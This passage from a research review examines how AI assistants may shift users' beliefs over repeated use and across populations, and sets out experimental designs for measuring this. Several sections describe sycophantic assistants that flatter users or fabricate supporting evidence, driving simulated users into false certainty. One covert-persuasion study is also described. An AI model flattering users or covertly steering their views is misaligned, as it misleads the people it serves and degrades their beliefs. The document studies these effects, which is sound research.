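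There is less evidence on personality. Au Yeung and colleagues cite research on social media in which frequent use was associated with more conspiratorial beliefs, but only among people already inclined to see conspiracies. Something similar may be true of assistants. Sharma and colleagues found higher rates of potential disempowerment when users seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. However, the same model rated both the users and the risk from the same transcripts, which could have inflated the association. These user characteristics are also states a person may be in during one conversation, not lasting traits.

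Susceptibility matters more if susceptible people also use assistants more. Suppose one user in ten moves 1 point away from the centre with each conversation, while the other nine move 0.2 points towards it. If everyone has one conversation, the average user ends up 0.08 points closer to the centre. If the susceptible users have five conversations each and the others still have one, the average user ends up 0.32 points further away, even though each conversation has the same effect as before.

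It isn't clear whether use and susceptibility go together in this way. Users gave the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged a higher share of positive ratings than average, so susceptible people might return more often. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, frequent users' choices converged most, but few of the decisions were about the personal matters where the Claude study found the highest rates.

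## How to account for repeated use and shared influence

Most of the effects described so far come from a single conversation, but people who use assistants every day may return to the same question many times. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations soon gives impossible answers. In the field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, one openly persuasive conversation moved support for a policy by 21 percentage points, so by this method five conversations would move it by 105.

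It makes more sense to compound the effect. In the linear model with w = 0.2 and b = 0.5, each conversation leaves a user at 0.9 of her previous distance from the centre. Ten conversations leave her at 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of her original distance. If she began 40 points from the centre, she ends up about 14 points away. The first conversation moves her 4 points and the tenth only about 1.5.

This assumes that nothing fades between conversations. Suppose instead that she regains half the distance to her original view after each one. If x is her distance just before a conversation, as a share of the original distance, then her distance before the next one is:

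0.9x + 0.5(1 − 0.9x) = 0.5 + 0.45x

The value of x stops changing at 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. From then on, each conversation takes her from 0.91 to 0.82 and she drifts back to 0.91 before the next, so a hundred conversations have hardly more effect than four.

The longer she waits between conversations, the more the effect fades. In a pilot for the field experiment, Kalla and co-authors paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, of which 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. If effects steadily lose 40 per cent every three weeks, someone in the example settles at 0.20 of her original distance if she talks to the assistant daily, and at 0.87 if she talks to it every three weeks.

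Other studies also find effects that outlast the conversation, though their results differ. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that people who had talked to a model with a duty-based morality later lost some of the shift but stayed above their starting point. People who had talked to a model that judged acts by their consequences showed no significant loss. Each group had only about 60 people, so the study could have missed a small loss in the second group. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days. They did not raise it, even though some of the chatbots had instructions to strengthen those views.

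Later conversations may also have less effect because the assistant has run out of new arguments. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that people changed their stance less often as a conversation went on, and seldom after the twentieth turn. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants had 12 conversations about personal matters. Their certainty after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly, and people with a sycophantic chatbot were no more certain than people with a neutral one. But participants could choose a different topic each time, so the study provides little evidence about returning to the same question.

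### How agreement could feed on itself

Later conversations could also affect beliefs more than earlier ones. If an assistant's agreement makes someone more confident in her view, she may state it more often and get more agreement. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*.

Their imagined user wants to know whether a claim is true. It is true, but she starts out 50 per cent sure of it. In each of 100 rounds, she tells the assistant that the claim is true or that it is false, with probabilities that match her current belief. The assistant then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one. With probability π, it gives whatever answer best supports what she has just said, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise,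 it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly. She assumes that it always picks at random and reports honestly.

The user follows Bayes' rule, so each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One piece against the claim makes her 60 per cent sure that it is false, and a second makes her 69 per cent sure. Once she has heard 12 more pieces against the claim than for it, she is over 99 per cent sure that a true claim is false, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

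They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π. When π was 0, almost nobody spiralled. The rate was already significantly higher at 0.1 and rose to one half at 1, where half the users became sure of the truth and half became sure of the falsehood, depending on what they happened to say early on. The average belief was still 50 per cent, but a population that began in complete agreement had split in two, much as in the model by Batista and Griffiths. An assistant that made up evidence at random, whatever the user said, misled fewer people.

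Making the assistant tell the truth reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a user keeps saying that a true claim is false. A truthful assistant can find evidence that supports her unless both pieces support the claim, which happens 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of the time. If π is 1, she hears support for the falsehood in 64 per cent of rounds, compared with 40 per cent from an impartial assistant. The balance of evidence she hears shifts towards the falsehood by an average of 0.28 pieces per round, and her confidence in it passes 99 per cent after about 43 rounds, even though everything she hears is true. With these settings, π has to exceed about 0.42 for such a user to drift further from the truth on average. Below that, she spirals only if she gets an unlucky run of evidence.

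Chandra and colleagues also modelled users who suspect sycophancy and estimate π from the assistant's replies, starting with no idea how large it is. Far fewer of these users spiralled. When π was high, they noticed that the assistant nearly always agreed with them and stopped relying on it. This left their confidence close to 50 per cent, so they avoided the falsehood but didn't learn the truth. The risk of spiralling was greater when π was moderate. With an assistant that made things up, it stayed significantly above the rate for an impartial assistant for π from 0.1 to 0.5. A truthful assistant misled suspicious users more than one that made things up, probably because selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

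These users can't tell which messages are honest and which are not, so they do worse than the users in Conlon and Schwardmann's model, who know roughly how much slant to subtract from every message. This fits press reports that Chandra and colleagues cite about Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two ChatGPT users who kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them.

The model shows that a careful reasoner can spiral, but not how often real people do. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or memories to check the assistant against. Chandra and colleagues chose settings that seemed plausible, and report that spirals become rarer if the user starts out leaning towards the truth. They compared a sycophantic assistant with an impartial one, which leads nearly every simulated user to the truth, rather than with no assistant, which would leave the user at 50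 per cent.

### What assistants do with two weeks of history

In the model, π stays constant, but real assistants might become more agreeable as they learn about a user. Jain, Park and colleagues tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot for two weeks for anything they would normally ask an assistant. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one conversation. Students sent an average of 90 messages each.

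The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted replies that didn't even hint that the user was at fault. When replying, the models had either no history, a student's whole conversation, or a short profile of the student based on that conversation.

| Model | Found no fault, without history | Change with the conversation (percentage points) | Change with the profile (percentage points) |
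|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Some of the increase occurred without any information about the student. Unrelated conversations of the same length raised agreement by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for part of their larger effect.

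Political mirroring followed a different pattern. Students rated how closely short explanations of policies reflected their own views, on a four-point scale. Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average, but students gave higher ratings when the model had inferred their politics more accurately. Compared with no inference, a very accurate one was associated with ratings about a quarter of a point higher for GPT-4.1 Mini and just under half a point higher for Claude. So b may rise for a user who asks a few questions that reveal her politics, but stay the same for one who spends two weeks asking about recipes and coursework.

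If memory raised b from 0.5 to 0.8, ten conversations with no fading would leave a user at 0.66 of her original distance from the centre instead of 0.35. That slows convergence without reversing it. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* quotes Jain as warning that heavy users may end up in an echo chamber they can't escape. The study did not test this, because it measured the models' replies, not students' beliefs. It also compared replies with and without history, so it doesn't show whether agreement grew steadily over the two weeks.

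How much weight people give an assistant could also change with use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had neither. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. However, a chatbot that seems closer is not necessarily more influential. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, but their intention to follow its advice did not increase.

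### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested whether small influences add up when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of the 3,160 participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of income. Its secret instructions were to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The researchers paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

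Eight weeks of this shifted the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (margin of error about 3 points). The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points (margin of error 4 points).

One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never saw a mention. More participants would have missed it if the researchers had not added an economic news story and suggested questions partway through. Politics in general also rarely came up. Only about 0.7 per cent of conversations on the platform concerned the midterm elections, even in the months before the vote.

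The mentions also had little effect when they occurred. Among people who heard at least one argument because of the secret instructions, attitudes shifted by an estimated 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard 1.87 such arguments on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their attitudes did not shift more.

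Length may explain part of this. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that limiting an AI to short replies at human speed made it about 4 points less persuasive. The limited AI still matched coached, elite competitive debaters, who moved opinions by almost 10 points. But it argued its case over about six replies, whereas a passing remark gives the user no sustained argument.

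The effect did not appear to build up over time. The shift was not significant in any of the seven weekly surveys, and the estimates did not rise. The effect may have faded, since it was 0.099 SD among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of the final survey and 0.059 SD among those who had one within a week. This is weak evidence, because the researchers looked for this pattern afterwards and people who chat about the economy just before a survey may differ from others. The researchers had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later but cancelled because the effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted.

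Both treatments pushed people towards the opposite side, so they should have narrowed the gap between supporters and opponents. The open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22 SD, which together would narrow the gap by 0.64 SD. The combined shift from the eight weeks of quiet argument was 0.08 SD. An assistant that agreed with its users might have a different effect, but that effect would also be limited by how often a given subject comes up. An assistant that raised politics more often might lose users. Even these few mentions made people rate the chatbot as more biased and made them slightly less willing to keep using it.

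### Influence between people

Users also pass on what they have heard. Suppose half the city uses an assistant, and it moves these users' average position on the rent cap from 50 to 54. If non-users then move halfway towards the users, their average rises from 50 to 52. The city's average rises by 3 points, of which the assistant's direct effect on users accounts for 2. Someone who compared users with non-users would find a difference of 2 points, which is half the assistant's effect on users.

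Conversations with other people can also correct an assistant's influence. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user lacks independent evidence, which a friend could provide by saying "that can't be right." Assistants might make such conversations rarer. In one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot felt less need to talk it over further than people who had used a neutral one. Over three weeks, though, people with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others, and were only slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

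The DeGroot model is a standard way to describe influence within a group. In it, each person repeatedly replaces her belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people she listens to. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, they all end up with the same belief, which is an average of their initial beliefs weighted by each person's influence. When no one has much influence, individual mistakes largely cancel out. But if one commentator has 40 per cent of the influence and is 10 points off, her error alone shifts the final belief by 4 points, even in a city of a million.

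### Errors that everyone shares

Whether errors cancel out depends on people making different mistakes. Suppose 10,000 residents estimate how many evictions a rent cap would prevent, and their errors are independent with an SD of 20. The error in their average has an SD of 20/√10,000, or 0.2. Now suppose they all consult an assistant that gives everyone the same estimate, which is 20 too high. Each conversation moves them a fifth of the way towards that estimate, and these shifts don't fade.

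| Conversations each | Error in the average | SD of the estimates | Typical individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 17.9 | 2.1 | 18.0 |

The typical resident becomes more accurate over the first three conversations, so she has good reason to keep asking. But the average of the residents' estimates becomes less accurate from the first conversation. Adding more residents wouldn't help, because the assistant's error is the same for all of them.

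Using several assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. If half the residents used one that was 20 too high and half used one that was 20 too low, the errors would cancel in the average. The Brazilian audit found 20 of 21 models left of the midpoint, which suggests that different assistants' leanings are far from independent. Mirroring would also preserve some variety, but it isn't a good remedy because it preserves people's mistakes along with their knowledge.

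### When assistants learn from their users

An assistant's shared error can also come from its users, if developers train new versions on what people write. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such an assistant to the DeGroot model. The assistant forms a weighted average of people's beliefs, people give that average some weight when updating their own, and the next version learns from those updated beliefs.

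An assistant gives more weight to people whose beliefs appear more often in its training data. Suppose supporters of the rent cap estimate 60 prevented evictions on average and an equal number of opponents estimate 40. If supporters write 80 per cent of the text, the assistant answers 56 instead of the group average of 50. A developer could correct for this only by knowing how people influence one another. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the assistant updates too quickly, no range of training weights reliably improves on having no assistant across the plausible social networks. If it updates slowly enough, such a range exists. Frequent retraining is a problem because the assistant keeps learning from beliefs it has already shaped. Separate assistants that each learn from one community or topic do better because a mistake in one spreads less easily to the others.

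This result describes where a consensus ends up. The model assumes that everyone eventually agrees, so the result can't be evidence that assistants will bring people together.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that the same loop can fix a whole population on a false belief. In their mathematical model, users keep getting fresh evidence from the world, but they also count their own opinions twice. Clara tells the assistant what she thinks, the assistant absorbs it, and she later takes its answer as independent confirmation. Lock-in occurs when:

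(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the assistant trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the assistant. A trust of 1 means giving the other's belief the same weight as one's own. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.11, the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1.21. Each pass through the loop multiplies everyone's certainty by 1.21, while fresh evidence adds only a fixed amount, so early errors soon outweigh anything people learn later.

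Whether having millions of users makes the condition easy to meet depends on how λ₁ changes as their number grows. If the assistant's trust in each user shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of users, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as a group grows.

They also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people played by GPT-4.1 Nano. Each began with an opinion on one of four topics from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an expert but only summarised the group's opinions. The artificial people repeatedly consulted the expert and revised their views. On all four topics, they ended up close together near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the example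 the paper describes most fully, they had begun in two camps with an average near the middle. So spread fell while average extremity rose, as with the four supporters of the rent cap who moved close together at one end.

Much of this follows from the set-up. The researchers told the artificial people how much to trust the expert, gave them nobody else to consult and supplied no new evidence. Language models also tend to conform more than people do, as Proma and colleagues found with their digital twins. The drift to the ends of the scale is more informative, because averaging alone would have left the group near the middle. But the drift may reflect how GPT-4.1 Nano rewrites opinions, and the simulation can't show whether people's opinions would shift the same way.

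The loop in Chandra and colleagues' model splits a population because the assistant repeats each user's own views back to them, so people drift towards whatever they happened to say first. In this model, the assistant repeats the combined views of all users, so people drift together. Real assistants do some of the first through memory and some of the second through training, and neither model shows which effect is stronger.

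For evidence about people, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5, which gives the hypothesis mixed support. The researchers could test three dates when a new version replaced an old one, and the trend turned downward at all three. But when they followed the most active users individually, only two of six measures fell significantly.

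Even a clear fall in this measure would be hard to interpret. It counts ideas in messages, so it would also drop if people still held varied views but learned to stick to questions the chatbot answers well. A new version of the chatbot may also attract different users or tasks. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomized experiments with people.

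## How to design a study that links conversations to population beliefs

The randomized experiments that Qiu and colleagues recommend would have to record what people and assistants say to each other in ordinary use, how individuals' beliefs change over the following weeks, and how the spread of beliefs changes across a population. None of the studies described so far reports all three.

### A design from start to finish

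A researcher who wants to know whether assistants are changing opinion on the rent cap in Clara's city first has to decide whose opinion she means (all adults, or only those who already use an assistant) and what people would do without an assistant. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to answer questions about ballot initiatives with either a chatbot, BallotBot, or the official digital voter guide. BallotBot reduced overconfidence and had no clear effect on which way people voted. Both results are comparisons with the official guide, and might differ if the comparison group had looked nothing up. In Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred, which is closer to what an AI guide would replace in practice.

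Next, she measures everyone's position and certainty, preferably some weeks before the first chat, because someone who has just written down 60 may stick to 60 to seem consistent. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) recorded party, ideology and trust in AI in a separate first survey, then used block randomization, sorting similar people into blocks and randomizing within each block. A study of spread should also use starting position to form the blocks, so that every group begins with about the same number of people near the ends of the scale.

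A researcher can randomize access to an assistant to measure the effect of using one, the assistant's style to measure the effect of sycophancy, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues randomized both in a three-week study, assigning people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one, or none. Their chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so a study meant to represent ordinary use would also need a default assistant with memory switched on.

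A researcher should ask for consent to collect transcripts before assigning anyone to a group, and keep surveying people who refuse. Participants in the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit could read every answer and hide parts of it before sharing it. Akbulut and colleagues told participants afterwards which version of the chatbot they had used, and let them have their data deleted.

After some weeks, the researcher asks the same questions again, including of people who have stopped using the assistant. Losing even a few participants can badly distort an estimate of how widely positions are spread. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to give up assistants for two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the experiment, 76 per cent of the two-week group answered a follow-up survey, but only 66 per cent of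 the one-day group did. Suppose positions follow a normal distribution and everyone more than two standard deviations from the average drops out of one group. That group loses under 5 per cent of its members, but its standard deviation falls by 12 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Finally, she reweights the answers to match the city's population.

### Five ways to vary exposure

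The simplest option is to assign people to use an assistant, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. This shows the effect of using it as instructed, among people willing to take part. But if the researcher also assigns the topic, she can't tell how often people would have raised it themselves.

A second option is to offer or encourage use and leave the decision to participants. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients of certain doctors at a Chinese hospital. Only 17 per cent of those offered it used it. The offer lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points. To get the effect of use, we divide the effect of the offer by the change in use:

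4.6 / 0.17 = 27 percentage points

This works if the offer affects prescriptions only by changing whether people use the chatbot, and if it doesn't make anyone use the chatbot less. The result applies only to people whose use depends on the offer, so it leaves out those who would use a chatbot anyway and those who never would.

An experiment that encourages people to use an AI assistant can show the effects of use only if the encouragement changes use, and often it changes use very little. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, sent Chilean students three messages about a course assistant, which raised reported use by only 11 percentage points, partly because students in the control group could use it too. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, gave Danish workers information about ChatGPT and found no change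 in their use of it.

The division also fails for the SD. Suppose encouragement brings a quarter of people to use an assistant, and their average position moves from 50 to 60 while their SD stays at 25. The SD of the whole group rises by about 1.5 per cent because the new users' average now differs from everyone else's. Dividing that rise by a quarter would give a 6 per cent increase in the SD among the new users, which didn't change. The researcher should instead estimate the new users' average position and average squared position, with and without the assistant, and calculate their variance in each case.

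The third option is to take assistants away. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to over thirty assistants. Losing access for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with losing it for one day. They didn't measure political beliefs, but a study with the same design could. This would show what happens when current users stop, which may not be the reverse of what happened when they started. If an assistant moved Clara from 60 to 65 last year, she won't necessarily return to 60 when she loses it. Stopping also changes what else people do, since some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead.

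A fourth option is to randomize whole communities, which captures what people pass on to each other. The trial behind *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'* (2025) randomly set the share of households that would receive a health programme in each of 176 Honduran villages, from none to all, and then randomly chose the households. A study of assistants and opinion could use the same design.

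Finally, a researcher can use a change that someone else made, such as when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared software developers in Italy with developers in Austria and France. Among developers in Italy affiliated with an organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for two business days, then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) also used the block, comparing developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal.

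Neither study measured political beliefs. To use the ban to study them, researchers would have needed a panel survey that was already asking the same people about politics in Italy and a comparison country. They would also have to assume that, without the ban, opinion in the two countries would have changed in parallel. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that people used more tools for bypassing censorship after the ban. Anyone who bypassed it would count as having lost access, which would make the estimated effect too small. The Reddit study by Wang and colleagues does measure a political outcome, but ChatGPT was released nearly everywhere at once, so there is no comparison country.

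| Design | What it identifies | Main difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned use | The effect of using an assistant as instructed | People may use it differently on their own | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Offer or encouragement | The effect of the offer, and of use among people it persuades | Few people may change their use | Chen and colleagues; Gallegos |
| Withdrawal | The effect of stopping, among willing current users | Earlier influence may remain | Zhao and colleagues |
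| Randomized communities | The effect of a given level of access, including influence between people | Needs many communities | The Honduran villages (health information, not AI) |
| Natural experiment | The effect of a change in availability on people who comply with it | Other events; people who bypass a ban | Kreitmeir and Raschky; *Beyond Code* (coding, not beliefs) |

Experiments of this kind can change political beliefs. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe a 2019 experiment by Chen and Yang that gave Chinese internet users tools for getting around censorship. Access alone didn't increase their demand for uncensored news, but access with encouragement changed their knowledge and political beliefs.

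### Why transcripts are not causes

Users shape their conversations, so a study can't isolate an assistant's effect just by using transcripts to compare people whose assistants mostly supported them with people whose assistants didn't. Suppose an assistant has no effect on anyone's beliefs. Committed supporters of the rent cap, at 80, ask for the best arguments in favour and get four supporting arguments for each opposing one. Lukewarm supporters, at 60, ask for the pros and cons and get equal numbers of each. People with one-sided chats would then score 20 points higher than people with balanced ones, even though the chats didn't change anyone's position.

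Adjusting for starting positions would fix the problem in this example. It wouldn't help if whatever led someone to ask for one-sided arguments, such as an eviction notice that morning, would have changed her opinion even without the chat.

One remedy is to limit what users can influence. Conlon and Schwardmann used a ready-made opening message, which limited users' influence on the first reply. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the chatbot opened every conversation on a set topic, but users guided the conversation from there. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) removed users' influence altogether by showing them pre-written answers. This isolates the effect of an answer's content, but participants couldn't ask about what mattered to them.

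This loses more realism the more the back-and-forth matters. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared a full dialogue against a conspiracy theory with a single AI message tailored to the participant. Relative to a control group, belief fell by about 13 points after the dialogue and 10 points after the message, so the message had nearly four fifths of the dialogue's effect. That share could differ for an assistant that isn't trying to persuade anyone.

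Another remedy is to randomize the assistant's replies during the chat. At each turn, the software could draft one reply with an opposing argument and one without, then pick between them at random. A difference in later beliefs would then be due to the choice of reply, not the user's question. Researchers can also use conversations from before the experiment, which the treatment can't have affected. Kalla and co-authors replayed such chats under their persuasive instructions to predict who would hear more arguments.

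Transcripts can still help explain an effect that random assignment has established. In the hospital experiment, the chatbot recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time, but recommended antibiotics without reservation in only 7.8 per cent of its mentions of them. Patients with access to the chatbot had more tests and received fewer prescriptions. These changes match the advice, which suggests that the advice caused them, though the experiment didn't randomize the advice itself.

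### How many people the study needs

Changes in spread are much harder to detect than changes in an average. For normally distributed positions, the standard error of the logarithm of the SD in a group of n people is about 1/√(2n), so the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 1/√n. To detect a difference 80 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent significance level, it has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). A 2 per cent fall in the SD changes its logarithm by 0.0202, so:

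n = (2.8 / 0.0202)² ≈ 19,000 people per group

With the same number of people, the researcher could detect a shift as small as 0.03 SD in the average position, or about 0.7 points if the SD is 25.

If encouragement changes AI use for only a quarter of the group, and the average position of that quarter stays the same, the standard deviation of the whole group's positions falls by about 0.5 per cent instead of 2. Detecting an effect a quarter as large requires about 16 times as many people, or over 300,000 per group.

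| Fall in the SD among users | Everyone in one group uses the assistant | The same, with a good baseline survey | Encouragement changes use for a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 400 | 13,000 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 1,800 | 52,000 |
| 2% | 19,000 | 11,000 | 317,000 |

These numbers are per group, before any dropouts. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people in each of their four groups, enough to detect a fall of about 14 per cent. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid, it would cost about $1.5 million to have 19,000 people go without assistants for two weeks.

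The number of people needed also depends on the shape of the distribution. Detecting a 2 per cent fall in the SD would take about 7,700 people per group if opinions were spread evenly along the scale, but about 48,000 if they had a sharp peak and long tails (a Laplace distribution). *Moving Beyond the Mean* (Santos et al., 2018) describes the Brown-Forsythe test for unequal variances and also recommends comparing coefficients of variation (the SD divided by the average). The coefficient is a poor choice for opinions because it changes when the average moves, even if the SD stays the same. If the average rises from 50 to 54, for example, the coefficient falls by 7 per cent. The plain ratio of SDs, which *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (2020) calls the variability ratio, avoids this problem.

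The third column of the table shows the benefit of measuring the same people twice. A baseline survey lets the researcher account for people who were already far from the middle before the study, instead of treating those differences as noise. *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) shows how to make this adjustment when the outcome is a difference in log variances. For normally distributed answers with a correlation of r between the two surveys, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r⁴, which is 0.59 at the table's correlation of .8. For an average, the factor is 1 − r², or 0.36, so a baseline survey helps less with spread than with averages.

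A study that measures people twice still needs a control group, because of regression to the mean. Suppose a researcher sorts people into two camps by their first answers and finds the camps 40 points apart. With the survey error from the earlier example, they will be only about 37 points apart in the second survey, even if nobody has changed their mind. The gap shrinks by the same amount in the control group, so she can subtract that change. In *Just the Facts*, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue and by 1.4 points in the control group, so regression to the mean could explain only a small part of the fall.

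A researcher who can't recruit 19,000 people per group could use the gap between camps as the main outcome. If the gap narrows by a fifth, as it did with Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot, and the spread within each camp stays the same, the overall SD falls by about 5 per cent. Detecting that fall takes about 3,000 people per group with one answer each, while detecting the narrower gap takes about 1,000.

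### When participants influence one another

Most experiments rely on the assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's answers. If Clara tells a neighbour in the control group what the assistant said, the two groups become more alike and the assistant's effect seems smaller than it was. *Embracing Spillover* (2026) explains that researchers therefore often randomize whole groups, sometimes surrounding each with a buffer zone that they leave out of the analysis (the "fried egg" design). Buffer zones work less well for opinions, because people in distant towns talk to each other online.

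Researchers can also measure spillovers by varying the share of people treated in each community. In the earlier example of a city where half the people use an assistant, comparing users with non-users showed only half the effect on users. Comparing that city with one where nobody has access would show the full effect of 4 points on users, 2 on non-users and 3 on the city overall. Cities where a quarter or three quarters of people have access would show whether the effect on non-users grows steadily or only appears once most of their acquaintances use an assistant. The Honduran trial used eight shares, including 5, 20 and 75 per cent of households.

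Chen and colleagues used a simpler version. They randomly assigned doctors to two groups, then offered the chatbot to half the patients of doctors in one group and to none in the other. Patients who weren't offered it had similar outcomes in both groups, so there was no sign that doctors had changed how they treated everyone. But only 17 per cent of patients who were offered the chatbot accepted, so even in the first group only about one patient in twelve had used it. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a city where half the adults use one.

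Gallegos took a cheaper approach to spillovers within a single community. He sent the encouragement to only a third of the students, to limit how much of it reached the rest, and asked everyone how they had heard about the assistant.

Randomizing communities requires more people. Suppose the SD of opinion within a town is 25 points on average, but this figure varies between towns with an SD of 1.25 points, for reasons unrelated to assistants. To detect a 2 per cent fall in the average within-town SD, a researcher would need about 100 towns per group even if she surveyed every resident of large towns. If she surveyed 200 people in each town, she would need nearly 200 towns and 39,000 people per group. Surveying more residents per town would help less than adding towns.

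### Outcomes to register in advance

Registering the outcomes and analysis beforehand makes it harder for researchers to pick the most striking result, and lets readers see what changed from the plan. *Ballotbot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2024), an analysis plan dated 10 October, before the vote, describes a two-wave survey, while their later paper reports three waves.

A study of both levels should register six outcomes and name one of them as the main one.

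| Outcome | What to decide in advance |
|---|---|
| Mean position | The questions, and which end of each scale counts as high |
| Spread | The ratio of SDs, and whether it applies within communities or across the whole population |
| Tails | Fixed cut-offs, such as below 10 and above 90 |
| Gap between camps | Which earlier answer sorts people into camps |
| Certainty | Whether people rate their certainty about their exact position or about which side is right |
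| Accuracy | Factual questions, and the source of the correct answers |

The cut-offs for the tails should be the same in every group. If the researcher counts people more than two of their own group's SDs from the average, the cut-off moves inwards as the spread falls, which can hide a drop in the number of people with extreme beliefs. Detecting a change in the tails also takes an even larger sample than detecting a change in the SD. In a normal distribution, a 2 per cent fall in the SD reduces the share of people beyond two of the original SDs from about 4.6 to 4.1 per cent. A study with 19,000 people per group would detect this only about half the time.

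The plan should also say what would count as a failure to link the two levels. Here are five warning signs:

1. Use barely differs between the groups. Any difference in beliefs then probably has another cause, and the absence of a difference doesn't show that assistants have no effect.

2. The SD falls among participants but not in a fresh survey of the same population. The participants may be unusual, or people with extreme views may have dropped out.

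3. The control group's beliefs change as much as the users' do. Events or regression to the mean could explain this, and so could spillovers, which only a community with no access can rule out.

4. The transcripts differ as intended, but beliefs don't. The assistant may have been more agreeable in one group without that making any difference to what people think, or the study may be too small to detect one.

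5. The conclusion reverses with reasonable changes to the population weights. The effect then depends heavily on who uses assistants, and the study needs more people from the groups whose weights matter most.
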